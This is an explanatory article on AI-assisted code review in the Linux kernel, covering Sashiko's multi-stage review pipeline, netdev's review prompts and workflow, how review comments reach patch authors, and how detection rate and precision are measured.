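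Tabba proposed using the MAINTAINERS file to name an owner for each subsystem's notes, who could be someone other than the code's maintainer. The owner would link each claim to a specification or to the source code, and each rule to real patches where people already know the right answer, so that the patches work as tests. For a rule about `devm_kmalloc`, one test could be a patch with a real leak, which the LLM should report, and another could be a similar patch using `devm_kmalloc`, which it should leave alone. If the LLM began to get either one wrong after someone edited the notes, the owner would know something needed fixing.

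### Using the kernel's own documentation

Many of these problems come from keeping the notes outside the kernel. A change to the code can make a note wrong without anybody noticing, and someone reviewing a patch for an older kernel may need an older version of the note. Mason compared the likely result to filling the prompts with ifdefs, which programmers use to include different code for different versions. If the notes were part of the kernel source, each kernel version would come with its own copy.

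Sean Christopherson, a KVM maintainer, gave a more practical reason in the April discussion. The experts already review changes to the kernel's documentation by email, and he didn't want to have to follow a separate project. He also thought it would be a shame if some of the best descriptions of the kernel were buried in files for AI. Gushchin thought better documentation was obviously worthwhile with or without AI, and hoped a program could generate prompts from it by leaving out information the LLM already had. He had warned in March that long notes might make reviews worse, so giving an LLM the entire documentation would probably not work well.

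Kicinski had started testing the idea on a small scale in January. AI reviewers kept missing a rule about `napi_consume_skb`, a function that frees a network packet after the kernel has finished with it. The function takes a "budget", which is normally the number of packets that a driver may process at once. A budget of zero signals that the driver is running outside its usual packet-processing routine, so a made-up number can cause the function to free the packet unsafely. Kicinski properly described the function in the comment above it to see whether this would help the LLMs. Xing (2026), in *Re: [PATCH net-next] net: add kdoc for napi_consume_skb()* approved the patch and supported adding more comments like it. The comment would also help human developers who have never used the function.

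In February, Kicinski complained that the agents rarely looked at the kernel's documentation, or even the comments describing the functions that a patch calls. He hoped this would change, because improving the documentation would be worthwhile if "something (even if not someone) will finally read it". He didn't want to write one set of instructions for people and another for bots. Mason was already working to get the agents to use the documentation more.

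On 26 May, Kicinski posted ten patches updating nine of netdev's documentation files, and wrote that he hoped to use the documentation in AI reviews instead of maintaining a separate collection of prompts. Rereading the documentation had made him slightly doubt it would help, but he still thought the direction was right. He was most hopeful about a new section on receiving packets, which covers when drivers should not drop them. As far as he knew, neither the agents nor the existing prompts included that advice.

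An LLM could give better advice on netdev patches if it knew the subsystem's written rules. In *Networking subsystem (netdev)*, the maintainers ask for local variables to be ordered from the longest line to the shortest, and describe `devm_` functions as acceptable but not preferred. An LLM that didn't know this might tell the engineer to fix `load_table` by switching to `devm_kmalloc`. That would work, and would be good advice in some other subsystems, but netdev's maintainers would prefer an ordinary `kfree`.

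The prompts were still outside the kernel source when Tabba wrote the October abstract. Developers at a kernel summit earlier that year had supported bringing them in, but had not decided what standard they must meet or who would be responsible for them. Netdev's guide for Linux 7.2 doesn't mention AI review. Kicinski's patches had therefore not replaced the separate prompts, although better documentation can help any agent that reads it.

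Copyright could complicate the move. Ts'o saw no problem with using LLMs to review code, but warned in April that pasting LLM-written text into the kernel's documentation might bring in passages from a published book. He thought it safer to have an LLM list the gaps and a person write the missing text. AI wrote most of the existing guides, so people may have to rewrite many of them first, which would also be a good chance to check them.

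### What better instructions can't fix

Gushchin pointed out that the big models have almost certainly trained on the kernel's source code, so the prompts mainly need to cover what has changed since then and unwritten "tribal knowledge", such as an agreement two maintainers made in a hallway at a conference. Someone can write that agreement down only if they remember it and realise that the prompts should include it. New contributors also lack this knowledge, but they can ask a maintainer, while an LLM will often go ahead with its best guess.

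Hardware is harder still, because whether a driver is correct may depend on what a chip does when two events arrive at once. The kernel source often doesn't explain this. The manufacturer's manual might, but not every manual is public, and chips don't always behave as their manuals describe. According to Tabba, Sashiko had reported bugs based on details of processor design that do not exist. Marc Zyngier, another KVM developer, complained that an agent being "creative about specifications" was especially annoying, because the reports sound plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving them. Notes that cite the specification should reduce such guessing where a public specification exists. Otherwise somebody has to test the device, which an LLM reading code can't do. When Kharat asked about AI review in April, the networking developer Andrew Lunn reminded him to run netdev's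 more mundane tests too.

An LLM can misapply a rule even when the notes state it correctly, and Tabba knew of no automatic way to check that correct notes lead to the right verdict. His test patches would catch some of these failures, but a new patch can combine familiar rules in a way that none of the tests cover. The instructions are also hard to transfer between models. Mason expected the orc prompts to need more changes before they worked properly with Gemini. In March, Gushchin described the arrangement as very fragile, because he and Mason used different models and procedures and could barely test each other's setup. Gushchin wanted to separate the facts about the kernel from the directions for running a review, so that every tool could share the facts, and Mason favoured working together.

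## How Sashiko reviews a patch

Google engineers built Sashiko, the bot that Posch mentions alongside Meta, and Google pays for its public service. Sashiko only comments on patches, so Posch's description of it as "supposed to handle code reviews" is too strong.

### Google's tool, the Linux Foundation's project

Google's AI & Infrastructure team built Sashiko, which is named after a Japanese style of stitching that strengthens worn cloth. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) explain the motive in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*. They argue that reviewing code has always limited the speed of large open-source projects more than writing it has, so better coding agents alone don't speed up development.

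The team worked on Sashiko for several months and wrote most of it with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool. Google's kernel engineers used Sashiko internally for some time, according to Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026). Gushchin announced the public service on 17 March 2026 and transferred the project to the Linux Foundation. Contributors now certify their right to submit code with a Signed-off-by line, as they do for the kernel, and the project has its own mailing list for discussing AI review in general. Google's engineers still have a lot of influence over the project. Gushchin reviews proposed changes, and Docs.rs' *Crate sashiko* lists him as the only owner of the published package.

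At launch, Sashiko reviewed every patch sent to LKML, the main kernel mailing list, and to several other lists, including linux-mm, the memory management list. *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) found 406 patch series from linux-mm in Sashiko's public data as of 1 April. An email from Christopherson, quoted by Frank (2026) in *Sashiko review email for kvm@xxxxxxxxxxxxxxx?*, shows that KVM's developers were getting reviews by May. "Most major subsystems" have adopted Sashiko, according to Gushchin's abstract in Netdev's *new age tooling bof* (2026), the programme for an informal conference session.

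Sashiko was still adding mailing lists in the summer. At the end of June, Raynal (2026) was settling the options for linux-mtd, the list for flash memory drivers, in *Sashiko to track linux-mtd*. A patch sent to a list that Sashiko doesn't follow can still get a review if its author copies the email to LKML, as many authors do.

### Finding the right version of the kernel

Sashiko collects patches from the kernel's public email archive using NNTP, a protocol for newsgroups. A patch series arrives as several emails, sometimes out of order, and Sashiko has to reassemble the series before reviewing it. If one email is missing, or the author's mail program has changed the spacing in the code, the later steps may fail. Sashiko can also take changes from the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab, but the project describes that feature as experimental and doesn't support it.

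Next, Sashiko needs a version of the kernel that the patch applies to. There are many versions, because each subsystem has its own tree and the trees change daily. An author can include a line naming the exact commit the patch starts from. For example, Park's documentation patch, *Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile*, ends with a "base-commit" line containing a 40-character identifier. The named commit normally comes first in Sashiko's ranked list of possible starting points.

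This doesn't always work. In *fix*, derekbarbosa, one of the project's collaborators, investigated series stuck with the status "Failed To Apply" and found four causes. In one, the author had named a commit from a subsystem's tree, and Sashiko had already downloaded that commit. But no named branch in Sashiko's copy led to it, so git failed to create a working directory from it, and Sashiko lost its best candidate even though the author had done everything right.

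If Sashiko finds a version that fits, it applies the patches there and gives the LLM access to the result. If it doesn't, there is no review, but the failure is visible. It is worse when a patch applies cleanly to the wrong version, because the mistake can go unnoticed. If the patch calls a function that has changed in the maintainers' tree but not in Sashiko's copy, the LLM would judge the patch by the function's old behaviour and could report a nonexistent bug or miss a real one.

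### Seven passes over the same patch

The LLM's part of the review has changed since March. The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the documentation for a version available by August, describes eleven stages. In each of the first seven, the LLM reviews the patch with a different set of questions.

In these stages, the LLM works from the patch, the relevant instructions and notes from Mason's review prompts, and any kernel code and history it looks up. It produces a list of concerns and a list of dismissed concerns, which are suspicions it investigated and rejected. Sashiko also includes a parser for C, the language of most kernel code, which probably helps it extract complete functions for the LLM.

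The imaginary patch to `load_table` shows how the work is divided. The third and fourth columns of the table are illustrations, not results from Sashiko.

| Stage | What the LLM checks | What it might find in `load_table` | What it could get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Whether the design makes sense and whether existing programs will still work | Nothing, if old tables are useless | It may not know that customers still have cards with old tables |
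| 2. Implementation | Whether the code does what the commit message claims, with no missing pieces or hidden side effects | The card will no longer start with an old table, which the message should mention | It may believe a confident but mistaken message |
| 3. Execution flow | Logic errors, unchecked results and error paths | If `read_table` fails, the new check may read leftover memory | It may guess what `read_table` does without looking it up |
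| 4. Resources | Leaks, and memory freed twice or used after it was freed | The early return leaks `buf` | It may not realise that another function frees the memory |
| 5. Locking | Deadlocks, and code that fails when two processors run it at once | Nothing | It may miss a conflict with code in a distant file |
| 6. Security | Memory overflows, leaked information, and data that changes after a check | Repeated bad tables could use up the memory | It may assume that an attacker can control the card |
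| 7. Hardware | Use of the device's registers and direct memory access | The version number may not be in the first byte | It may invent details that only the manufacturer's manual contains |

Separate stages help with the haphazard searching that Kicinski described. An LLM doing one long review might find the leak in `load_table`, report it and never check the locking. Sashiko has the LLM start again and check the locking, whatever it has already found. The LLM can still miss a locking bug, but it is less likely to skip locking altogether.

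The seven stages are less independent than seven human reviewers because they normally use the same model and many of the same notes. One wrong note could mislead the stages on execution flow, resources and security, and their agreement would then add very little evidence that they were right.

The patch author's name can also affect the review. In June, Tabba, who wrote the arm64 and KVM notes, proposed hiding names and email addresses from the LLM. His proposal, *anonymize author identity, calibrate severity, surface subprocess errors* (ftabba, 2026), reports that in separate tests, models had consistently deferred to well-known maintainers and criticised the same patch more when it carried a lesser-known name. The change would have kept the Fixes tags, because the LLM needs them to trace the code's history.

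Another contributor doubted that hiding names would work. They gave Gemini Flash 3.5 a patch by Christoph Hellwig, a prominent kernel developer, with his name removed, and it guessed the author correctly. Its explanation cited the subject of the patch, Hellwig's blunt style and his typing mistakes. One correct guess about a famous developer doesn't show that hiding names is useless, and Tabba replied that shorter patches would be harder to attribute. Gushchin objected for a different reason. He wasn't sure that gentler reviews for experienced developers were bad unless they made Sashiko miss serious bugs, and he suggested testing that first. Tabba agreed to drop the change.

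### From concerns to a report

The last four stages turn the concerns into a report that a developer can read. Stage 8 merges duplicate concerns from the first seven stages. For the engineer's patch, the leak from stage 4 and the memory exhaustion from stage 6 have the same cause, so they should become one item. The leftover memory from stage 3 is a separate bug, but it involves the same added `if` line. If the LLM merged it with the leak, this second bug could disappear from the report.

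Stage 9 compares the remaining concerns with the dismissed ones. Suppose stage 3 had dismissed the leak on the assumption that `read_table` gives the buffer to another part of the driver, which frees it later. That would conflict with stage 4, which reported the leak. The LLM is supposed to settle the conflict by checking the code, and a concern goes forward only if it survives that check. This is a sensible way to remove false positives, but a badly reasoned dismissal can also remove a concern about a real bug.

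In stage 10, the LLM verifies each concern again, filters out more false positives and rates the rest as critical, high, medium or low. A strict filter makes the review shorter but drops some real bugs. In the spring, Gushchin thought that Mason's prompts had initially been "heavily biased towards avoiding false positives" and had missed real issues because of it, although he had no firm figures. He understood that Mason was planning to relax the prompts a little.

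Tabba's June proposal also covered the ratings. According to Tabba, Sashiko rated nearly everything critical or high, including remarks about code that never runs, because the LLM concentrated on how bad the bug would be if it were real. He wanted the LLM to consider who can trigger the bug, what happens if they do, and how confident it is before choosing a rating. A bug that nobody can reach could then be rated low at most, and a low-confidence finding medium at most. The leak in `load_table` could not be rated high unless somebody could realistically make the card present bad tables.

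Tabba tried this on a series of 40 patches containing five confirmed bugs. The false-positive rate fell from 0.54 to 0.44, and the reviews found as many of the confirmed bugs as before. Tabba acknowledged that the difference could be chance, since the test was only two runs. Gushchin liked the question about who can trigger a bug but had found LLMs poor at judging their own confidence. He also thought Sashiko already handled critical and high-severity bugs quite well, and that most of the remaining work was on false positives among less severe ones. He asked Tabba to submit the changes separately.

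Stage 11 turns the confirmed findings into a polite email reply, much like Mason's `review-inline.txt`. Even when a finding is correct, the LLM can quote the wrong line or explain the bug badly at this stage.

### What one review used

Netdev hasn't published token counts for its reviews, but Conffab's March article includes the summary of a review from Google's service. Reviewing the first patch in a series, Sashiko reported one high-severity issue and nothing in the other three categories. It used 1,795,946 input tokens and 2,506 output tokens, or more than 700 input tokens for every output token.

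The input is large mainly because each lookup resends the conversation so far, as in classic mode. For example, forty requests averaging 45,000 tokens would total 1.8 million. The output is small because a request to see a function takes only a few words and the final report has one finding. The output count may also exclude the LLM's hidden reasoning, since 2,506 tokens is very little for a review with several stages.

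At a hypothetical price of $2 per million input tokens, this review would have cost about $3.60 before any discount for repeated text. That would be fairly cheap for finding a real high-severity bug. But Sashiko has to do most of the same work for patches with no bugs, which it can't identify in advance.

At least one stage raised the one high-severity finding, and it survived the later checks, as the leak in `load_table` did. The bug may still predate the patch, because Sashiko instructs the LLM to read the surrounding code. In `load_table`, for example, the original function already passed the buffer to `apply_table` without checking whether `read_table` had filled it. The engineer's new check also reads the buffer, so a comment about leftover memory would be partly about an old mistake.

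According to a reader commenting on LWN, a review of a light sensor driver series, posted on 14 March, was entirely about problems that existed before the series, and half of it concerned lines that the patch only showed as context. Such comments may be correct and useful to the driver's maintainer, but someone submitting a small change might not want to repair the rest of the driver to get that change accepted. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* also raises the possibility that the same old bug will turn up in the review of every nearby patch until somebody fixes it.

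### Sashiko or a coding assistant

When someone uses Mason's prompts in a coding assistant, the assistant reads the instructions, finds the code and determines when to stop. Sashiko is a separate Rust program that manages the review itself and sends requests directly to an LLM company, so it doesn't need an outside command-line agent. Sashiko also determines the order of the stages, so the LLM can't end the review partway through.

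Mason's orc mode mainly splits a review by pieces of code. Sashiko mostly splits it by type of bug, so the LLM reviews the same change several times. This should be better at finding bugs that the LLM would find only by looking for that type, but it uses a lot of computation for a two-line patch.

Anyone can run Sashiko on their own computer before posting a patch. The command `sashiko review` checks the latest commit in a temporary copy, so it doesn't disturb the developer's files, and it sends no emails. The engineer could find the leak in `load_table` before anyone on netdev saw it. Sashiko would still send the code, along with related files and commits, to the LLM company. This hardly matters for a patch that will soon be on a public mailing list, but an employer might object if the driver were for a card it hadn't announced. The Linux Foundation leaves it to users to make sure they may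 share the code and to monitor their spending.

Sashiko uses Gemini by default, but users can choose Claude or many other models. Corbet pointed out in March that an open-source reviewer running on Gemini isn't truly free software, because the model is proprietary. The current version partly addresses this by connecting to any service that uses the same interface as OpenAI's, including many programs for running open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A developer with powerful enough hardware could then do the whole review without an outside company, though perhaps with a weaker model.

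Sashiko can also get LLM answers through command-line coding tools, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. When Kicinski tried this combination in April, it did worse than the review prompts alone. He didn't explain why. One likely reason is that a coding tool has its own instructions and way of looking things up, which may interfere with Sashiko's.

No one is known to have repeated that comparison, and both Sashiko and the models have changed a good deal since then. The project now documents setups for at least four such tools, which makes the combination easier to use but doesn't show that its reviews have improved. A developer who already pays for a coding tool could test both methods on a few old patches with known bugs. Without such a test, Kicinski's advice to use the prompts directly is still the best available, but it is weak evidence about how the two methods compare in December.

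### Netdev's own installation

Netdev runs a second copy of Sashiko on its bot site. It uses the same open-source program as Google's service, but netdev chooses the model and has to fund it. When Kicinski replied to Kharat in April, netdev's copy used Claude and Google's used Gemini.

The about page on netdev's Sashiko site gives a different impression from Kicinski's account. It credits Google with providing all the computing power and tokens, and says the service reviews every submission to LKML. Both statements fit Google's service much better than netdev's. The page probably came with the software and nobody edited it, so Kicinski's account is more reliable.

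Both copies can review a networking patch if its author also sends it to LKML, and the author may then have to deal with overlapping reports. If Claude and Gemini both report the leak in `load_table`, that is better evidence than two stages of one review agreeing, because different companies trained the models. The models can still make the same mistake, especially if both rely on the same incorrect note from Mason's prompts.

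With its bigger budget, netdev could now run Sashiko once with each model, as Kicinski wanted in April, but he hasn't publicly described the new setup in detail. Combining the results would take a separate final pass, because Sashiko's eighth stage only merges findings within a single review. That pass would need a rule for bugs that only one model reported. Discarding them all would remove many hallucinations, but also the real bugs that justify paying for a second model.

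## How review comments reach developers

On netdev, maintainers try to read each AI review first and pass on only the comments that deserve an answer. Google's Sashiko service publishes its reviews on a website and emails them only for subsystems that have asked for it.

### Netdev's route through a maintainer

After a series arrives, NIPA runs a small script that submits it for AI review. In one NIPA log, the script requests a review in orc mode, the version of Mason's prompts that uses several agents, and exits without waiting for the result. The review service returns an ID and the address of the web page where the review will appear.

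The address ends in an access token, which works like a password, and the log shows only a placeholder for it. So netdev's maintainers can probably open a review before the patch's author can. Developers have shared review links that contain no token, so at least some of the pages become public later.

In February, Kicinski said the AI reviews were useful partly because of the netdev maintainers "who try to pre-screen" them. For the engineer's patch, a maintainer would check that nothing else frees `buf` and then forward the comment about the leak. The word "try" suggests that some comments get through unchecked, and Kicinski mentioned cases where the AI had misled authors.

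An AI review can arrive in an email from the maintainer's own address. Kicinski, for example, sent the mailing list a review by the netdev AI bot on 24 March. The patch's author may find it hard to tell which program wrote the comments, as Kharat did in April, or whether the maintainer agrees with all of them.

Netdev doesn't promise AI comments within a set time. According to *Networking subsystem (netdev)*, maintainers generally sort new patches in less than 48 hours, but a screened comment has to wait until a maintainer has read it.

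It isn't clear whether maintainers still screen the reviews now that several models run on each patch. The quoted parts of Kicinski's August message don't mention screening. Some hallucinations will remain, so maintainers still have a reason to screen, but extra models also find extra bugs, which means more comments to check.

### Buchwitz's documentation patch

In a discussion of a network driver, Dragos Tatulea went through Sashiko's findings on the mailing list. Kicinski thanked him for "reviewing the review", which takes a lot of maintainers' time. Another message suggested guidance asking authors to run review tools before posting. In April, Nicolai Buchwitz (2026, *net/mlx5e*) replied that netdev already had a help page for this and offered to add it to netdev's documentation.

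The patch followed the same day. Buchwitz (2026), in *[PATCH net-next] docs*, wrote that Sashiko automatically reviewed patches posted to netdev and published the results on its website. Patch authors should check there and fix valid findings before a maintainer had to pass them on. Buchwitz linked Kicinski's email of 24 March as an example of a Sashiko review.

Fernando Fernandez Mancera pointed out that this review came from the netdev AI bot. The patch also linked instructions for running reviews locally, which came from the same bot. An author who followed the proposed text would have looked for netdev's reviews on Google's website. Buchwitz admitted mixing up the two services and agreed to describe them separately.

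Fernandez Mancera also objected to telling authors to act on the findings. As he understood it, authors received AI comments only after a maintainer had read them and thought they made sense. If inexperienced authors went to the website instead, they might spend time fixing bugs that didn't exist. Laurent Pinchart wrote that he would take it "pretty badly" if someone told him to act on a hallucination-prone tool before a maintainer had sorted its comments. But he wanted the documentation to describe any procedure authors were supposed to follow.

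But netdev may not have had such a procedure. Fernandez Mancera, who wasn't a maintainer, thought there was no official one and suggested using the patch to define one. Buchwitz promised softer wording and asked how much detail to include. No second version of the patch is known, and the guide for Linux 7.2 still has no section on AI review. Three weeks after the patch, Kicinski apologised to Kharat for "not having the source of truth" and explained that things were changing quickly.

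### Google's website and email by request

When Google's service opened in March, its reviews were available only on its website. Developers of two email tools, b4 and hkml, were already adding ways to fetch them. BPF's own service already sent reviews by email, and Gushchin planned for Google's to do the same, but only for subsystems that requested it. Stoakes thought emailed reviews were premature for memory management.

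Anyone can read the website, so normally a patch's author, or someone looking for bugs to exploit, can see a review as early as a maintainer can. Subsystems can set an embargo, which presumably delays the release of a review. Raynal was inclined not to have one for linux-mtd, and Michael Walle, another developer on that list, didn't know what the option did.

People forget to check the website for reviews. In *Sashiko reviews for the LSM mailing list*, Salaün (2026) wrote that most of the reviews of patches for Landlock, a kernel security feature, were valuable, but that he had forgotten to check for them several times. The LSM list covers Linux security modules, which restrict what programs may do. Paul Moore suggested starting reviews for that list without email so that people could judge them first. Salaün replied that the reviews were already online and that almost nobody would read them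 without emails, so this wouldn't even be an experiment.

In June, Salaün counted 41 mailing lists in the file that holds Sashiko's email settings. The discussions on individual lists show how much the choices varied:

| Mailing list or subsystem | Position on AI reviews by email | Date |
|---|---|---|
| BPF | Already had them, from its own service | March 2026 |
| Memory management | Stoakes thought them premature | March 2026 |
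| DAMON, which monitors how programs use memory | Had opted in | April 2026 |
| linux-hyperv, for Linux on Microsoft's virtual machines | Had opted in | May 2026 |
| KVM | Website only; Christopherson proposed adding email | May 2026 |
| SELinux, a security module | Trying out Sashiko | June 2026 |
| LSM | Website only; Salaün had drafted a change to add email | June 2026 |
| linux-mtd | Still choosing who should receive them | July 2026 |

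Maintainers who want review emails for their subsystem also have to choose who gets them. On linux-mtd, Raynal preferred replying to everyone in the thread. Walle wanted the emails to go only to the maintainers, who would check the comments and forward the good ones, because he feared that patch authors would otherwise respond to useless or wrong suggestions. Takahiro Kuwano leaned toward Walle's view. Walle's proposal would be close to netdev's arrangement, although the patch author could still read everything on the website.

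If a review goes only to the author, the author might redesign a patch on Sashiko's advice and send the human reviewers a second version with changes that none of them had discussed. To prevent this, Danilo Krummrich asked in May for such emails to tell authors to raise the findings on the list before acting on them.

Patches often go to several lists with different settings. Christopherson noticed in May that Sashiko had sent a review only to him and to linux-hyperv, although the patch had gone to many more people. Gushchin confirmed that the settings caused this. Sashiko could reply to everyone, but some kernel developers strongly oppose AI, so he left the decision to each list's maintainers. Christopherson thought the partial delivery was worse than some unwanted email. He had been answering Sashiko's comments without realising that most of the patch's recipients couldn't see them, and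 somebody else could easily have reported the same bugs.

Christopherson mainly wanted emails about KVM on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. But KVM developers for other processors use the same list, and Sashiko's email settings could only apply to a whole list. Janosch Frank, another KVM developer, would accept at most one email per thread, with a link to the findings. Christopherson wanted a separate email for each patch, because with a link, developers would have to copy a comment back into the thread to discuss it.

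Maintainers also need to know when a review has finished without finding anything. Sashiko used to report this by sending a Reviewed-by line, as a person would. A developer objected that many tools automatically copy later emails to the addresses in those lines, and that nobody might be reading the emails sent there. Gushchin stopped sending the lines in May until developers could agree on another way to report a clean review. That was sensible, because a maintainer could easily mistake such a line for a person's approval.

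### What the author has to do

Netdev's guide tells authors to address all feedback before posting a new version, and it makes no exception for AI comments. An author should treat an AI comment that a maintainer has forwarded much like one the maintainer wrote.

If the comment is right, the author corrects the patch and notes the correction in the new version's change log. If it is wrong, the author replies on the mailing list and explains why. For example, if `load_table` had used `devm_kmalloc` and no `kfree`, the engineer could answer a leak report by pointing that out. The guide also asks authors to revise the commit message to answer any questions from reviewers. This might help even when the comment was wrong, because the next reviewer, human or AI, may have the same question.

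An author's obligation to respond is less clear when no maintainer has endorsed the comment. Netdev's guide doesn't require authors to check Google's website. DAMON's maintainer updated that subsystem's documentation with guidance on using the reviews (Park (2026), in *[PATCH] Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile*). Christopherson suggested that a subsystem receiving too many bad comments could declare it optional to answer, or even read, Sashiko's emails.

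An AI comment cannot formally block a patch on netdev. Maintainers decide a patch's status in Patchwork, which records whether it is under review, accepted or in need of changes. Patch authors and a few senior reviewers can also change the status with an email command, but the guide doesn't give AI reviewers that ability. A maintainer can still mark a patch "Changes Requested" because of an AI comment, and the author then has to send a new version. A plausible but unanswered comment can also delay a patch while a maintainer checks it.

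Netdev's 24-hour rule adds at least a day for each new version. The next review may raise new issues in code the author hasn't touched, which Kicinski described in February as the main frustration with AI reviews. An author who makes every change requested in the first review may therefore still need a third version.

Authors can avoid some of these rounds by running a review before they post, using Mason's prompts or Sashiko's local command. Sashiko can check a whole series this way, and the author can discard false positives without taking up anyone else's time. Netdev's guide forbids posting patches just to run them through the automatic checks.

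A patch that gets a clean result when its author runs the review locally may still draw comments on the mailing list. The Linux Foundation warns that results vary from run to run, and netdev uses more models than most authors can. According to NIPA AIR's instructions, authors who want help with the prompts should reply to the mailing list thread that led them to the instructions and copy in Mason.

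### Old bugs found in new patches

Some comments correctly identify a bug that existed before the patch. Netdev's guide doesn't specify who should fix it. The patch's author is already working on nearby code and may be the easiest person to ask, but might not know the code well enough to fix the bug safely.

In April, Gushchin was working on a way to separate existing bugs from new ones. His idea was to leave existing bugs out of reviews of new patches and put them in a database that maintainers could consult. Sashiko would merge duplicate reports and index the bugs by source file and subsystem, so maintainers would see a limited number of bugs in the code they look after.

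Under Gushchin's plan, the engineer would hear about the new leak in `load_table`, while the older bug, the missing check on `read_table`, would go into the database. If Sashiko found the same missing check while reviewing ten later patches, the maintainer would still have only one entry to deal with. But some cases would be hard to sort, and this is one of them because the engineer's patch gives the old bug a new effect.

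Gushchin worried that many bugs in the database would "remain there forever". Authors who want a patch accepted have a reason to address comments on it, but nobody has a deadline for fixing the bugs in a database, and some old drivers barely have an active maintainer. He therefore considered letting each subsystem choose between the two methods. That would suit the kernel fairly well, because a subsystem with busy maintainers and many newcomers has different needs from one where the same few experts write most of the patches.

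Kicinski suggested having the LLM write the simpler fixes. This might shorten the list, but a person would still have to review each fix. There is no known announcement that the database is in use, and in mid-May Kicinski was still dealing with old bugs that Sashiko had reported in reviews of new patches.

### From an AI comment to an accepted fix

One of those bugs was in the kernel's traffic-shaping code, which controls how much bandwidth different kinds of network traffic get. On 10 May, Kicinski posted a batch of fixes for this code. Google's service reviewed them and reported the bug, which was older than the batch. On 15 May, Kicinski (2026), in *[PATCH net 0/2] net*, posted two patches in response.

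The code keeps the settings for each shaper (one set of bandwidth limits) as an entry in a table. New settings are provisional until the network card has accepted them, and then the code puts a "valid" mark on that slot in the table. Any code that wanted to read the settings first checked the mark and then fetched the entry. Kicinski had assumed that the mark and the entry always changed together, but they didn't, so this could happen:

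1. A reader sees that a slot is marked valid, but the processor interrupts it before it fetches the entry.
2. Another part of the kernel replaces the entry with new, provisional settings.
3. The reader resumes and fetches the provisional entry as if it were valid.
4. The card rejects the new settings, and the kernel frees the entry while the reader is still using it.

An ordinary test would rarely expose this bug, because the interruption has to come at exactly the wrong moment.

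The first patch prepared the code by copying the settings one field at a time. The second put the "valid" flag inside the entry itself, so a reader now fetches the entry and then checks that same entry. It also changed how the kernel frees rejected settings:

```c
-		kfree(cur);
+		kfree_rcu(cur, rcu);
```

The new call uses RCU, a kernel mechanism that delays freeing memory until any code that might be reading it has finished. The patch credits Sashiko in a "Reported-by" line, and its Fixes tag names the much older change that first let users set and delete shapers.

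Simon Horman reviewed the series on 20 May. He passed on another suggestion from Sashiko, to reword a code comment that still referred to a "mark", but added that he didn't feel strongly about it. Kicinski replied that Sashiko was "very picky about these comments" and that the word was still fine. He left the comment unchanged and applied the series to netdev's tree of fixes less than half an hour later. He had posted the series a little over five days earlier. Netdev sends that tree to Torvalds about once a week.

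This old bug was unusually easy to handle. Kicinski knew the code, was already repairing it and could accept the patches himself once Horman had approved them. A newcomer with the same report might have needed a maintainer's help to confirm that the bug was real. The exchange about the wording is more typical of how netdev handles AI comments. A human reviewer relayed a suggestion with an opinion of it, and the author declined it and explained why.

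## How accurate the reviews are

Two numbers describe how accurate a reviewer is. The detection rate is the share of the real bugs that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that are right. Suppose the engineer's patch to `load_table` leaks `buf` and also reads leftover memory when `read_table` fails. An AI reviewer reports the leak but misses the other bug. It also wrongly warns that two processors could overwrite each other's data in `buf`, though every call reserves its own buffer. Its third comment, that `kfree` might receive an empty pointer, is wrong too, because the function has already returned if `kmalloc` failed. The reviewer found one of two bugs, so its detection rate is 50%. One of its three comments was right, so its precision is 33%. Kernel developers more often talk about the false-positive rate, usually meaning the share of comments that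 are wrong, which here is 67%.

An LLM reviewer can easily raise its detection rate at the expense of precision by questioning every line, or do the reverse by reporting only the most obvious leaks. Gushchin has measured Sashiko's detection rate on a large set of bugs, but has measured its precision only roughly.

### The test on 1,000 bugs

Developers can use Fixes tags to find existing test cases for AI review. They can have an AI review the change that a tag names as if it were new, then check whether the AI reports the bug. If the leak in `load_table` had reached the mainline and somebody had fixed it six months later, the engineer's original patch could be one of these test cases.

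Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs with Fixes tags, without filtering out the hard ones. In March 2026 he announced that it had found 53% of them using Gemini 3.1 Pro. A couple of months earlier the result had been in the low 30s, and he credited the improvement to better models, a better review procedure and better notes on each subsystem. He didn't think 100% was possible, because some bugs, such as tricky build failures and performance problems, are very hard to see by reading code. The Linux Foundation's documentation for the version available in August lists 53.6% with the same model.

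With 1,000 cases, chance in which bugs were chosen would normally move the result by only about three percentage points either way. The scoring is a little less certain. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) borrowed Sashiko's grading scheme for their own test in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*. Under that scheme, an LLM judges whether each finding is an exact match for the known problem, a partial match or a miss. Gushchin didn't specify in the announcement how partial matches counted towards the 53%.

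Such a set contains only bugs that somebody has since found and fixed. It leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet, which may well be harder to find. By early 2026 some of the people finding these bugs were using AI, and a bug that one LLM has already found is probably easier than average for another to find.

### Comparing AI with human reviewers

Gushchin pointed out that human reviewers had missed every one of the 1,000 bugs. According to the documentation, this already puts Sashiko "in some sense" above the human level. That doesn't follow, because people could only have scored zero. The test includes only bugs that needed a repair with a Fixes tag, and a bug that a reviewer catches on the mailing list never reaches the mainline, so it needs no such repair.

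Suppose a group of new patches contains 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 80 of them. The other 20 get merged, and developers fix them later. Sashiko then reviews the patches that introduced those 20 bugs and finds 11. Sashiko scores 55% on this test and people score 0%, even though people caught 80 bugs and Sashiko might have found only 40 of those 80 if it had reviewed the patches at the start. A test using only bugs that Sashiko had missed would be just as unfair to Sashiko.

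"Missed by human reviewers" may also mean that hardly anybody read the patch. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) sampled memory management discussions from 2024 and found that 53.2% of the proposed patches had no review. Some of those patches were presumably never merged, but a maintainer can merge a patch that nobody else has read closely.

The test results are still useful to netdev maintainers, who want to know whether an AI review finds bugs that would otherwise get through, not whether to choose Sashiko over Simon Horman. On this evidence, it finds quite a lot of them. If about half of the bugs that now reach the mainline could be caught on the list, that would be a big improvement, provided that developers fixed them properly and the wrong comments didn't waste too much time.

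The real share could be lower than 53% because Gemini's training data may include the fixes for the bugs Sashiko was tested on, or emails about them. Training on the corrected version of a function can help a model detect the fault in the original, even if it hasn't memorized the exact patch. Testing on "recent" bugs reduces this risk, but Gushchin didn't give the bugs' dates or compare them with Gemini's training cutoff.

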